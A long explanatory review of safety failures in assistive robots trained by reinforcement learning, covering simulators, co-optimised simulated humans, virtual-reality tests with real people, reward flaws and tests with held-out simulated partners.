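# Safety failures of robots trained by reinforcement learning to feed, dress and care for people who move unexpectedly

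## How robots learn to assist people, and what counts as unexpected behaviour

Physically assistive robots help people with daily tasks that injury, illness or age has made difficult, such as eating, dressing, washing or scratching an itch. The robot is usually an arm, fixed to a wheelchair or standing next to the person, that holds a fork, a cloth or the shoulder of a garment. Researchers train many of these arms by reinforcement learning, in which the arm learns by trial and error, mostly with a simulated person in a computer simulation. The trained robot can fail, and may hurt someone, when a real person moves in a way that the simulation didn't include.

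*Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two such failures. In one, a robot was drawing a long sleeve up a participant's arm when the participant lowered the arm, and the sleeve caught beneath the elbow. The fabric almost completely hides a lowered arm, so the camera gave the robot little information. Some participants who made this movement pulled hard enough to drag the garment and the gripper down with them. In another trial, the participant reached up to scratch their head. The robot made the inward turn meant for the elbow while the sleeve was still on the forearm, then moved sideways in front of the person without making further progress. Both were ordinary movements that the researchers had asked participants to make.

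Faster unexpected movements occur during meals. *Feel the Bite* (Jenamani, Stabile and colleagues, 2024) describes what a human caregiver has to do when a spasm throws the head of the person eating forward. The caregiver pulls the fork back at once if it is still on its way to the mouth, but lets it move with the head if it is already inside, to avoid injury. A difference of a few centimetres in the fork's position can therefore change the right response. Jenamani and colleagues handled this with a classifier trained on labelled recordings and controllers they chose by hand. Reinforcement learning leaves much more of the choice to the training process.

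### Learning by trial in a simulator

A policy is the learned rule that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. In practice it is a neural network, which can be small. *Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019), an open-source simulator of six care tasks, used networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. Ten times per simulated second, the network receives the position and orientation of the gripper, the angles of the arm's seven joints, the force at the gripper and the position of the relevant parts of the person's body, such as the wrist, elbow and shoulder. It then outputs a small change in angle for each joint.

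The robot learns from a reward, a number the program gives each step, rather than from demonstrations of the right movement. Training adjusts the network so that the total reward goes up. In the itch-scratching task, the reward rises as the tool nears the itch and makes small scratching motions there with less than 10 newtons of force (roughly the weight of a one-kilogram bag of sugar). The program subtracts points for fast movement, for pressing on other parts of the body and, in the feeding task, for spilling food on the person. Each deduction has its own weight, and the points a policy gains by finishing the task can in principle make up for those it loses by pressing too hard. The penalty therefore discourages excessive force but does not rule it out. Erickson and colleagues observed this in a task where the robot lifts a person's arm back onto a bed. The trained policies often lifted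 with the thin edge of the tool, which put high pressure on the arm, even though this lowered the reward.

The training algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which runs the current policy for a batch of trials and then increases the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected. It keeps each adjustment small so that one misleading batch cannot undo what the policy learned from earlier ones.

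Each policy in *Assistive Gym* trained for 10 million steps, or 50,000 trials of 20 seconds. With a real person, that would take about 278 hours of continuous assistance, much of it from a robot that had hardly begun to learn. This is the main reason for training in simulation, with a simulated human in place of the person. The simulated human is a computer model of the body, moved by a script or by its own learned policy. Simulation is also fast. On a rented 36-processor machine, training took two hours for scratching and 19 for drinking, though dressing took about six days because simulating cloth takes a lot of computation.

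Cloth is also hard to simulate realistically. Hao and colleagues could not get their simulator to model fabric stably over a moving arm, so they trained the first version of their policy on still arms in many poses. They also left out force, since current simulators model it poorly for garments. Such differences between simulation and the real world, which make a policy perform worse on a real robot, are called the sim-to-real gap. Newer simulation work has not closed this gap. *Learning to Assist* (2026), which trains simulated humanoids to support another body, reports failures when the helper must grasp and lift the recipient's arms, and leaves transfer to real robots as an open challenge.

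### Two agents and one reward

He, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks*, treat assistance as a two-agent decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The name is long but the parts are simple:

- a set of states S, each a full description of robot, person and surroundings at one moment, including facts that the robot cannot see;
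- two sets of actions, A_R for the robot and A_H for the person;
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a_R, a_H), the probability of the next state given the present state and what both agents do;
- two sets of observations, Ω_R and Ω_H, with a function O that determines what each agent gets to sense;
- one reward function R(s, a_R, a_H), which both agents share;
- a horizon, the number of steps in a trial (100 in their itch-scratching task).

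"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the two actions, and "decentralised" means that each agent chooses its action based on its own observations. In the itch-scratching task, the robot receives its own joint angles, the positions of the person's joints and the contact forces, while the person senses their own joint angles and the gripper's position.

The robot is not told where the itch is or how far the person can move. During training, the simulator uses both facts to compute the reward, so the policy can gradually learn to pick up clues about them from the way the simulated person moves. There is no reward signal with a real user, so the policy's ability to guess where an itch is from the movement of an arm must come from training or from watching the new person act.

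The goal is to maximise J(π_R, π_H), the expected total reward when the robot follows policy π_R and the human follows policy π_H. A robot policy's performance therefore depends on its human partner, meaning the real or simulated person whose movements affect the outcome.

The shared reward is somewhat questionable because it assumes that the person wants what the program scores. The mathematics doesn't require the person to pursue that reward, since π_H can be any behaviour. But researchers often create simulated humans by co-optimisation, which trains the robot's policy and the human's together for the shared reward and so produces partners who try to help. Co-optimisation is unlikely to produce a π_H that behaves like a person in a coughing fit.

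### Why a person is harder than a changed object

This problem is called distribution shift. A learned system encounters situations in use that differ from those in its training, and its training does not determine how it behaves in them. He and colleagues (2022) formalise this with two collections of human policies, D_train and D_test. The robot trains with partners from D_train and must perform with partners from D_test. An out-of-distribution partner is one whose behaviour falls outside the range used in training.

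Robots that work alone also face distribution shift, and engineers have a fairly good remedy for it. They list the physical properties that might vary, such as friction, payload or lighting, and draw their values at random from wide ranges during training. A cup's weight stays fixed throughout a trial, but a person picks a new action at every step, and that action affects the next state along with the robot's. *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) attributes the difficulty to the person acting independently and so changing the state to which the policy must respond. People also react to the robot. Someone may lean away from a gripper that comes in at an odd angle, which puts the robot in a state it has rarely met, and its next movement may then be odder still. Human habits have no agreed list of parameters that engineers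 could vary at random, so He and colleagues (2022) expect any simulated population to miss some of the people a robot will meet.

The person's movement can also deprive the robot of information it needs. Hao and colleagues point out that a slight change of elbow angle under a sleeve can snag the garment without the camera detecting it.

A person who moves can also help the robot. Erickson and colleagues found that simulated people who moved cooperatively usually made the robot's work easier, for example by rotating the arm so that the tool could reach an itch on its underside. But a policy that has always had such help may depend on it. In a study by He and colleagues (2023), policies succeeded nearly 100% of the time with the simulated human they had trained with. One author then played a difficult user in virtual reality and reported that extending an arm sent one of two policies into "unstable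 rotating behavior". This is an anecdote from a single tester who knew the system well, with no count of how often it happened, but it shows that a near-perfect score with the training partner is weak evidence of how a policy will perform with a different partner.

### What people do that training leaves out

A movement is unexpected if the robot's training or plan did not allow for it, so even an ordinary movement, such as coughing at dinner, can be unexpected. The studies deal with about five kinds of unexpected movement, which differ in their cause.

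Involuntary movements include spasms, tremor and coughs. Jenamani and colleagues distinguish contacts caused by spasms from three other kinds of contact between fork and mouth: collisions caused by the robot's errors, nudges of the tongue that guide the fork, and bites. Their 3,072 recorded examples came from six people without mobility limitations, so the spasms were acted. *Assistive Gym* simulates tremor more crudely. It picks an angle of up to 20 degrees when it creates the simulated human, then shifts the target position of the arm or head by that angle, alternating direction at each step. A policy could learn to handle this regular shaking without ever being trained on a violent jerk.

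Fatigue and changes of posture are slower, and probably far more common. Many people with mobility impairments struggle to hold an arm in a convenient position for long. In a study by Hao and colleagues, most of the eight participants, aged 21 to 29, had tired arms towards the end of a session of 24 dressing trials. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Dressing in Motion* that most dressing research still requires the person to keep the arm fixed throughout. Their robot, which learns by imitating demonstrations, lets the arm move, but only after it is in the sleeve.

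A third kind of unexpected behaviour is a different strategy or preference. These partners want the task done, but faster, for example, or with less effort on their own part. In *Assistax* (2025), a benchmark for assistive reinforcement learning, the robot trained with five simulated partners and was then tested with 625 new ones. The researchers deliberately made the test hard by training the robot with the five partners whose preferences gave the most weight to speed, which kept the overlap with the test group small.

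Non-cooperation means that the person is momentarily doing something other than the task. Participants in the dressing study waved, or took a phone from a pocket and scrolled while the robot pulled at the sleeve. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* lists mealtime disruptions that Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues compiled with a community researcher who has quadriplegia. These include the user no longer wanting the bite, getting drawn into a conversation or taking only part of the food.

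Deliberate testing is the last, and the most open to objection, since few people who need help with eating will try to defeat the robot. He and colleagues (2023) partly agree. They argue that a policy may fail under a small movement that nobody would make, yet cope with large movements that people make all the time. They therefore use the natural-adversarial frontier, a curve that shows the worst robot performance human movement can cause at each level of resemblance to normal movement. They also keep the hostile tester, as a stand-in for the wider range of users that a robot would meet over long use.

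Unexpected movements with different causes can produce the same sensor readings. A person's arm may drop because they are tired, reaching for a phone or checking what the robot will do, and the camera registers a dropped arm in every case. The right response depends on the cause. A tired person probably wants the sleeve to follow the arm down, while a person who has changed their mind wants it off.

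### Five kinds of failure

*Unwanted contact* occurs when the robot, its tool or the garment touches a part of the body that it does not need to touch for the task. In their itch-scratching task, He and colleagues (2023) reduced the reward whenever the robot touched the person anywhere except the itch.

*Excessive force* is contact, wanted or unwanted, that presses or pulls harder than a stated limit. Researchers set very different limits. Erickson and colleagues penalise more than 10 N near the target, Hao and colleagues end a dressing trial above 18 N, and the feeding robot of Nanavati and colleagues stops moving at 1 N as the fork approaches the face. A count of excessive-force events therefore means little without the force threshold, which is the measured contact force at which the robot must stop or change its action. Contact area also matters, as with the thin edge of the lifting tool.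 The force can also come from the person, as it did when participants lowered their arms and did much of the pulling themselves.

In a *stalled or snagged task*, the robot keeps moving or pulling without making progress. Hao and colleagues stopped a trial after more than ten consecutive steps without progress, about ten seconds at their robot's pace. A stall in mid-air wastes time, but a sleeve caught under an elbow is worse because each further pull puts force on the arm.

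*Unstable robot motion* means swinging, spinning or jerking that serves no part of the task. It can begin without contact, and then a force sensor gives no warning until the arm hits something.

*Freezing* is a halt, or a series of halts, when the task could safely have continued. The clearest example comes from a system that did not use reinforcement learning, the feeding robot in *WAFFLE* (2025), which stops and proceeds according to a learned model of bite timing. Participants opened their mouths in anticipation as the food came near, which inadvertently made the robot stop. The researchers then had the robot complete its approach whenever it was within 5 centimetres of the mouth. This removes the needless halt, but the timing model can no longer stop the fork over those last 5 centimetres, where a cough or a turned head matters most. Force thresholds involve a similar trade-off, since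 a lower threshold prevents some hard contacts but causes more interruptions. Halting is also not always the cautious choice. When a spasm comes with the fork already in the mouth, the caregiver in Jenamani and colleagues' account moves with the head, and a robot that held the fork rigidly still would be hazardous.

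## Policies trained with simulated people and tried on real people in virtual reality

A robot trained in simulation learns only from the people its simulator can produce. In several studies, those people come from *Assistive Gym*, the simulator that Erickson and colleagues released in 2019. Its model of the human body and the reward that scores how the robot treats that body therefore affect which movements these robots can handle.

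### The person in the simulator

*Assistive Gym* offers six tasks and four commercial robots (the PR2, Baxter, Sawyer and Jaco). In the feeding and drinking tasks, the robot brings a spoon or cup of small spheres to the person's mouth. In itch scratching, it reaches for a random point on the right arm. In bed bathing, it wipes markers spaced 3 centimetres apart off the right arm of a person lying down. In dressing, it pulls the sleeve of a hospital gown up the left arm, and in arm manipulation, it lifts an arm that hangs off the bed.

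The simulated human is a man or woman of average build with 40 movable joints. The program gives each new person one of three impairments: tremor, muscle weakness or a limited range of motion. To simulate weakness, it multiplies the maximum torque of every joint by a random factor between 0.25 and 1. To limit the range of motion, it multiplies the joint limits by a factor between 0.5 and 1. Because each person has only one impairment, the robot never practises with someone who has both a tremor and weak muscles.

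How far a real joint can turn depends on the positions of other joints. A neural network trained on recordings of human movement therefore checks the arm's pose at every step. If the pose is impossible, the simulator returns the arm to its most recent possible pose. The check only classifies poses as possible or impossible, and the reward has no term for discomfort near the limit, so the robot is not penalized merely for holding an arm just short of its limit.

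A simulated person who moves can change ten joint angles in the arm or four in the head. The simulator gives the robot the positions of the relevant body parts, which a real robot would have to estimate with a camera or a pressure-sensing mat. Erickson and colleagues also limited the strength of the robot's motors to make high forces less likely. A trained policy may be gentle partly because of that limit, so it might apply more force on a robot with stronger motors.

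### One time step of the reward

At each step the simulator adds two numbers, r(s) = r_R(s) + r_H(s), where s is the state. The first scores progress on the task and the second scores how well the robot respects the person's preferences:

r_H(s) = −Σ α_i ω_i C_i(s)

Each C_i is a cost, ω_i is its weight and α_i is 1 or 0 depending on whether the cost applies to the task. There are seven costs:

- speed of the gripper (weight 0.25);
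- force away from the target (0.01);
- force near the target, if above 10 N (0.05);
- food or water spilled on the person (1.0);
- food or water entering the mouth at high speed (1.0);
- force from a garment on the body (0.01);
- high pressure from a large tool (0.01).

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) outlines the task part of the reward for itch scratching. The robot loses points for distance from the itch and for large joint movements, and gains points for each valid scratch. A scratch is valid if the tool touches the skin close to the itch, has moved far enough since the last contact and presses no harder than a set maximum.

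The exact formulas are in the simulator's source code, so a worked example needs some assumptions. Suppose force penalties equal the measured force in newtons, distance is measured in metres with a weight of 1, a valid scratch earns 1 point, and the deduction for joint movement is negligible. A Jaco arm scratches 2 centimetres from the itch with 8 N of force while its gripper moves at 0.2 metres per second. At the same time, the robot's elbow presses on the person's chest with 20 N.

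- The distance costs 0.02 and the scratch earns 1.
- The speed formula adds the speeds of a left and a right gripper and counts a single arm twice, so the cost is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10.
- The force on the chest costs 0.01 × 20 = 0.20.
- The force at the itch is below 10 N and costs nothing.

The total is 1 − 0.02 − 0.10 − 0.20 = 0.68. If the tool pressed with 14 N instead, the scratch would no longer count and the force would subtract another 0.05 × 14 = 0.70, for a total of −1.02.

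Under these assumptions, a few newtons of excessive force at the itch are enough to cancel the reward for a step, but a step that puts 20 N on the chest still earns a clearly positive net reward. The force on the chest would have to reach 88 N before the net reward fell to zero. That figure depends on the assumed bonus for a scratch, but the published weights penalize a newton in the wrong place only one fifth as much as a newton of excessive force in the right place.

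### Still partners and helpful partners

Erickson and colleagues first trained every robot with a person who held still, then trained new policies with an active person who had just enough strength to lift the arm and head against gravity. They tested each policy in 100 trials and reported the success rate of the robot with the highest reward in each task.

| Task | Still person | Active person |
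|---|---|---|
| Itch scratching | 54% | 68% |
| Bed bathing | 24% | 81% |
| Feeding | 88% | 99% |
| Drinking | 72% | 79% |
| Dressing | 26% | 89% |
| Arm manipulation | 8% | not tested |

The average gain across the five tasks is 30.4 percentage points, most of it from bathing and dressing. Erickson and colleagues left out arm manipulation because an active person could often lift their arm back onto the bed without help.

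These figures somewhat overstate how well the policies work. Each policy was the best of three training runs. The robot with the highest reward differed between the two columns in every task except itch scratching, where it was the Jaco in both. An active person didn't help every robot, and Baxter's average reward for scratching fell from 225 to 83 when the person was active. Most importantly, each robot was tested with the same active person it had trained with.

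### Training the robot and the person together

Co-optimisation, the method behind these active humans, came from dressing research. In *Learning to Collaborate from Simulation for Robot-Assisted Dressing*, Clegg, Erickson and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robots and simulated people to work together to dress the person in a hospital gown or a T-shirt.

1. The program creates two separate neural networks, one for the robot's policy and one for the person's.
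2. Each trial starts with the garment in a random position and, in some versions, with a random degree of impairment. The person's network receives a number for the impairment, such as the factor that scales muscle strength. The robot's network does not, and has to infer it.
3. A hundred times per simulated second, each network takes in its own observations and outputs a change in target joint angles. The robot's observations include the force at the gripper and readings from six proximity sensors that can detect the body through cloth at up to 15 centimetres.
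4. The simulator computes one reward for both, based on the full state of the cloth, the robot and the person.
5. After 40,000 decisions, or about 67 trials of six seconds, the training algorithm adjusts both networks to increase the expected reward. It repeats this cycle 700 to 1,500 times, which takes about a day on a 36-processor machine.

The first reward, which Clegg and colleagues took from work on people dressing themselves, produced aggressive robots. They stretched the garment against the person's neck or shoved the person with large forces. Clegg and colleagues then added a penalty based on f_max, the largest force on the person's body at that moment:

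r_c = −½ tanh(w_scale (f_max − w_mid)) − ½

This term is close to 0 for light contact, −0.5 at the chosen midpoint w_mid, and close to −1 for hard contact, so a robot that is already pressing hard receives almost no extra penalty for pressing harder. The term had a weight of 5, compared with 40 for progress in the one-armed gown task, so even violent contact could lower the reward by no more than 5 points per step.

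The forces remained high. With a fully able simulated person, the largest contact force stayed below 50 N (about the weight of a five-kilogram bag) in only 9% of trials. When the robot was trained from scratch with an additional penalty proportional to the force, it learned to avoid contact by holding the gown just out of reach, so it never dressed anyone.

A curriculum in which the pair first learned to dress under the weak penalty and then continued under the stronger one worked better. The share of trials below 50 N rose to 95% for the fully able person, and from 2% to 91% when two robots dressed both arms. For people with muscle weakness, it rose from 33% to only 65%. About a third of their trials still exceeded 50 N, nearly three times the 18 N at which Hao and colleagues stop a dressing trial with a real person.

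With a fully able simulated person, the one-armed task succeeded in 100% of trials. Clegg and colleagues then gave the person impairments that neither policy had been trained on. Success stayed at 100% with involuntary arm movements, which they simulated as random noise of up to 15% of each joint's range. It fell to 53% with muscle weakness and 57% with a restricted elbow. Policies trained for weakness reached 99%, and those trained for a restricted elbow reached 95% to 99%, depending on the range. Random jitter seems to cause such a robot less trouble than an arm that cannot rise or bend as far as it did in training. The simulated involuntary movement is also fairly mild, since the noise includes nothing like a large spasm in one direction.

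These policies moved fast, dressing an arm in about 1.5 seconds. In simulation, scaling every action down to a fifth lengthened this to 3.8 seconds and reduced success only from 100% to 94%. Slower movement would give a real person more time to react.

In the physical test, a PR2 robot put a gown sleeve on the arm of a Meka humanoid robot, which stood in for a person holding still apart from involuntary movements. Clegg and colleagues trained only the PR2's policy for this test and ran it at 0.4 times its learned speed. It succeeded in 18 of 20 trials with a straight arm and all 20 with a bent arm, and the force at the gripper never exceeded 8.35 N. The result is good evidence that a dressing policy can transfer from simulation to a real robot, but the test did not include the collaboration that the robot and the simulated person had learned.

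### How a pair settles on its own habits

A robot and a person can often work together well in more than one way, and co-optimisation needs to find only one. In a made-up scratching task, the person can turn their arm inward or outward, and the robot can approach from the left or the right. Inward with left and outward with right both work and earn 1 point each, while the other two combinations earn nothing.

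Suppose that early in training the person happens to turn the arm outward in 60% of trials. The robot then scores 0.6 on average for choosing the right and 0.4 for choosing the left, so training shifts it towards the right. This raises the person's average score for turning outward, so the person does it more often, until the robot always chooses the right and the person always turns outward. In another training run, the person may turn inward slightly more often at first, and the pair may end up with the opposite habit. Each robot would then score 1 with the person it trained with and 0 with the person from the other run.

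The reward doesn't reflect this, because training never mixes the pairs. He et al. (2023) saw the first half of the process in *Assistive Gym*. They trained four robot-human pairs with identical settings except for the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a run. The simulated people moved differently in each pair, and all four ways of moving looked reasonable. This comparison shows that the habits are partly arbitrary, but it doesn't measure what happens when the partners are swapped.

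The failures with unfamiliar impairments in the dressing study suggest the same conclusion, but some of the drop from 100% to 53% may come from the simulated person's policy, which had not been trained with the weak arm either.

A mismatch of habits is not always dangerous, because a real person could also adapt. Someone who sees the gripper coming from the right can turn their arm outward, and after a few days may do so without thinking. But to adapt, the person must be able to see what the robot is doing, understand how to move in response and make that movement, which many people who need this kind of robot physically cannot do.

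### Real people in virtual reality

In *Assistive VR Gym*, Erickson, Gu and Kemp (2020) had a real person control the simulated human's body. The participant wears a headset, holds a controller in each hand and sits in a real wheelchair or lies on a real bed that matches the virtual one. The headset's position sets the height of the virtual body and the pose of its head and waist. The program calculates the arm joint angles from the position and orientation of the controllers. The robot that assists this body exists only in the simulation, so it cannot injure anyone.

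The first round used eight policies, one for each combination of two robots and four tasks, all trained with simulated people who held still. The study therefore tests how well the simulated bodies matched real ones, without the effect of habits that a robot and a simulated person can learn by training together. The networks also had no memory of earlier steps. Erickson and colleagues argue that such policies respond only to the current pose and so do not need realistic human motion in training. That seems right as long as people move into poses that the training covered.

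Policies trained with simulated people often did not work with real people in virtual reality. In early trials with members of the laboratory, the robots sometimes failed even to approach the person. One PR2 moved away from the person it was supposed to wash, and a Jaco moved behind the wheelchair instead of scratching the person's itch.

The researchers traced these failures mainly to two differences between simulated and real bodies. Every simulated man had the same height, as did every simulated woman, and training had included no variation at the waist. Real people vary in height and lean. They therefore changed two things in the simulation:

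- They drew the torso height, from hip to the centre of the head, at random from 50 to 70 centimetres for men and 44 to 64 centimetres for women.
- They set each of the three waist joints at the start of a trial to a random angle within 10 degrees of upright.

The reward and the training procedure did not change. In simulation, the revised policies had about the same rewards and success rates as the originals, so simulated tests alone gave no reason to prefer them.

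The researchers then compared both sets of policies in a formal study of eight able-bodied participants, four women and four men aged 19 to 24. Each participant did 16 trials of 20 seconds, one for every combination of task, robot and policy, in a varied order. The researchers told them what to accomplish but not how. A trial succeeded if the robot got at least 75% of the food or water into the mouth, made at least 25 scratching motions near the itch or wiped off at least 30% of the markers, depending on the task.

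| Task and robot | Original policy, simulated people | Original policy, real people | Revised policy, real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding, PR2 | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Feeding, Jaco | 75% | 63% | 45% |
| Drinking, PR2 | 59% | 75% | 75% |
| Drinking, Jaco | 32% | 0% | 42% |
| Scratching, PR2 | 35% | 25% | 45% |
| Scratching, Jaco | 48% | 0% | 62% |
| Bathing, PR2 | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Bathing, Jaco | 28% | 0% | 0% |

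With the original policies, the PR2 and the Jaco both averaged 46% success in simulation. With real people, the PR2's average rose slightly to 50% and the Jaco's fell to 16%. Erickson and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the robots' positions. The Jaco sits at a fixed point on the wheelchair, while the program chooses a good position for the PR2 near the person. The simulation scores therefore did not predict which robot would do better with real people.

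The PR2 did better at feeding people and helping them drink when the people were real than when they were simulated. A likely reason is that real participants could lean towards the spoon or cup, while the simulated figures stayed still. Unexpected movement helped the robot here, as long as the person was willing and able to help.

With the revised policies, the Jaco's average success rate rose from 16% to 37% and the PR2's from 50% to 55%. The Jaco improved greatly at scratching and drinking but got worse at feeding. Bathing never reached the threshold for success, although its average reward rose from −87 to −18 for the PR2 and from −126 to −16 for the Jaco. The overall direction of the results is more trustworthy than any single figure, since two of the published rates, 45% and 42%, are hard to explain when eight participants with one trial each can only produce multiples of 12.5%.

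Participants also rated statements about each trial from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). On average they disagreed that the original policies had assisted them successfully, with a mean of 1.2 for bathing, and agreed that the revised ones had. They also rated the revised policies higher for comfort and for expected safety with a real robot. All three differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

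The ratings may favor the revised policies because the robot always used one in the practice trial before each task. Participants therefore knew the revised style of movement before the comparison began, and may have found the original one stranger than they otherwise would. Their safety ratings also describe how they felt about a robot that could not touch them. The study gives no separate count of hard contacts, so a higher rating does not show that the revised robots pressed less.

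Later body measurements support the explanation for the failures. The participants' torsos were 51 to 58 centimetres tall, which differed significantly from the torso heights in the original simulation (p < 0.001) but not from those in the revised one (p = 0.29). Comparing average head positions gave a similar result. With eight young adults, the lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence of a match. But a small change to two features of the simulated body evidently produced a large part of the improvement, and nobody had noticed the need for it until real people took part.

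Erickson and colleagues state that their policies still assume a person who cooperates with the robot. The participants had good reason to cooperate, and nobody asked them to cough, drop an arm or change their minds.

### Faults in the reward

Better simulated bodies do not help if the reward scores the wrong thing. He et al. (2023) found that the original itch-scratching reward did not fully capture two kinds of bad behaviour, swinging the arm and touching the person unnecessarily. The weights in the worked example help explain why, since a 20 N force on the chest lowered the reward by only a fifth of a point. The researchers increased the penalty for distance from the person and added one for hitting parts of the body other than the arms.

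A fault like this affects testing as well as training. Researchers usually report the reward and the success rate, and success in scratching is measured by counting scratches. A trial in which the robot scratches 25 times still counts as a success even if the robot swings its forearm into the person's shoulder between scratches.

Instead of writing a better formula by hand, engineers can have the robot learn the reward from people's preferences. A person looks at two recorded attempts, τ_A and τ_B, and says which is better. The usual model assumes that the probability of preferring τ_B is

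exp(r(τ_B)) / [exp(r(τ_A)) + exp(r(τ_B))]

where r(τ) is the total reward of an attempt. A neural network learns a reward that makes the recorded choices as likely as possible, and ordinary reinforcement learning then trains the robot on that learned reward.

Tien and colleagues tested this method on the feeding and scratching tasks of *Assistive Gym*. They replaced some of a well-trained robot's actions with random ones to produce 324 attempts of very different quality. They then used the simulator's reward to label the better attempt in each of the 52,326 possible pairs. No real person took part, so the labels had no human errors. They trained new robots on the reward learned from these labels and compared them with robots trained on the simulator's reward.

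| | Feeding | Itch scratching |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward picks the better of two new attempts | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success of robots trained on the learned reward | 60% | 1% |
| Success of robots trained on the simulator's reward | 99% | 97% |

The learned reward agreed with almost every comparison but still produced robots that behaved badly. In feeding, some moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. Almost all of the recorded attempts had approached from the front, and the network had learned to reward a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance. If positions in front of the mouth count as positive, the signed difference is 10 when the spoon is 10 centimetres in front, 0 at the mouth, and −10 when it is 10 centimetres behind. Reducing the signed difference therefore brings the spoon closer until it reaches the mouth, then moves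 it farther away behind the mouth.

In the scratching task, the learned reward gave points for certain movements of two joints that had nothing to do with the itch, so the robot turned the last section of its arm in circles while holding the tool near the target. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes such errors as a form of causal confusion, in which a model relies on something that merely accompanied the right answer in its training data. It compares them with a video game in which the coin is always on the right, so a program may learn to run to the right instead of going for the coin.

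More comparisons raised feeding success from 6% with 780 pairs to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with the full set, but made almost no difference to scratching. Scratching improved sharply only when Tien and colleagues gave the network a ready-made signal for whether the robot had just made a valid scratch. Missing information did even more harm in feeding. When the learned reward could not take the food into account, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and success was 4%.

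A real caregiver who saw a spoon go behind someone's head would mark that attempt as bad, but the network's training data included no such attempt because hardly any occurred in the recordings. Tien and colleagues therefore suggest collecting new comparisons as the robot learns, so that people can judge its odd behaviour when it first appears. That is probably the best remedy for this fault, provided that the odd behaviour first appears in a simulator. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the robot for straying from the recorded data, but the results got worse.

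### Who is still missing

Later work has made the simulated bodies more varied. *Scalable Customizable Robot Learning with Humans* (Abbeel and Dragan, 2022) reports progress on adding SMPL meshes to *Assistive Gym*. SMPL is a body model built from scans of real people. It can represent many body shapes, which addresses part of the problem found in the virtual-reality trials. However, more accurate body shapes do not make the simulated people behave more realistically.

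There is very little data from real care. Wu, Tong and colleagues note in *Embodiment Meets Environment* (Robotics: Science and Systems, 2026) that the people who most need robotic help are the least represented in existing datasets. For comparison, they cite RT-1, a general-purpose robot model that required about 130,000 demonstrations over 17 months. Feeding and dressing would need data on that scale from continuous contact with people, which is slow to collect and risky for participants. A few datasets record how human caregivers work, but according to Wu and colleagues, none captures the full complexity of physical contact between a person and a robot.

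They propose relying less on data. Their system, E2-CARE, combines a library of reusable skills with rules about the situation, such as not pointing a knife at a person, and a safety filter that enforces the most important rules while the robot moves. They evaluated it in hundreds of simulated homes and in user studies of two care tasks. This evaluation adds variety in rooms, furniture and robots, which the earlier simulators largely lacked, but that differs from variety in how people move, such as when a person's arm drops halfway through a task.

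The simulations also exclude some people by design. Clegg and colleagues never reduced muscle strength below 10% of normal, because their method needs a person who can take some active part in dressing. In *Assistive Gym*, the lower limit is 25%. Neither range includes people who cannot move their arms at all, although the still figures in *Assistive Gym* come close as long as nothing else moves the figures. Neither simulator represents people with strong spasms and little voluntary strength, for whom a robot's help and its mistakes would both matter a great deal.

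## Tests with simulated partners the robot never trained with

Researchers test how much a robot relies on the habits of its training partners by holding some simulated people out of training, then pairing the robot with them while keeping its policy fixed. If J_train is the average reward with the training group and J_test is the average with the held-out group, J_train − J_test estimates how much of the robot's performance depended on having trained with its partner.

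Testing a robot with simulated partners it never trained with puts nobody at risk, and a computer can repeat the test thousands of times. But the same researchers build both the training partners and the test partners, usually with the same program, and the difference in the robot's performance between the two groups depends heavily on how the researchers divide them.

### Itches in an unfamiliar part of the arm

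He and colleagues (2022) built a test of this kind from their scratching task, in which the robot cannot observe the itch. They divided the arm's surface into four equal portions. People with itches in three portions formed the training group, and people with itches in the fourth formed the test group.

The researchers co-optimised each simulated person with a robot that did know where the itch was, so people with different itches learned to move differently. To vary how much the people moved, the researchers penalised effort by subtracting c_p‖a_H‖² from the shared reward at each step, where a_H is the person's action and c_p is the action penalty. People with a low penalty swing their arms more and sometimes scratch the itch themselves, while those with a high penalty hold steadier and expose the itch to the robot.

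There were three populations, each harder than the one before:

- a line population, with itches along a line on the arm and an action penalty of 3;
- a whole-arm population, with itches anywhere on the arm and the same penalty;
- a mixed-activity population, with itches anywhere and penalties of 3, 3.5 and 4, each trained with two random seeds.

The training group had 12 people from each of the three portions for every penalty. The penalties cover a narrow range. He and colleagues also show people trained with penalties of 0, 10, 30 and 60 to illustrate the effect of the penalty, but they used none of these in the scratching experiment.

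### Predicting the person's next movement

Their method, PALM (Prediction-based Assistive Latent eMbedding), gives the robot a running estimate of what kind of person it is helping. At each step it works as follows:

1. The program collects the last four steps of the interaction: what the robot sensed, how it moved and how the person moved. The person's action here means the change in their pose, which an external camera could track.
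2. An encoder turns this history into z, a code of four numbers. The encoder is a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a summary forward.
3. A decoder, a smaller network, receives only z and predicts the person's next action.
4. The robot's policy receives the current observation together with z and chooses the robot's movement, a_R = π_R(o, z).

The prediction is there to shape the four-number code, not to guide the robot's actions directly. If four numbers are enough to predict what someone will do next, they probably contain information about where the itch is and how much the person can move.

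The encoder and decoder, with adjustable weights θ and φ, learn by minimising

L_pred = ‖D_φ(z) − a_H,t+1‖² + c_KL · KL(E_θ(z; τ) ‖ N)

The first term is the squared difference between the predicted action D_φ(z) and the action the person actually took. In the second term, τ is the recent history and N is the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in the code, and the KL divergence measures how far the distribution they define is from N. For one number, it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). A number with μ = 0 and σ = 1 adds nothing to the loss, while one with μ = 2 and σ = 1 has a divergence of 2 and, with c_KL = 0.1, adds 0.2. This penalty keeps the codes close together and overlapping, so a new person's code is more likely to land among those of similar people than in a region where the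 policy has never acted.

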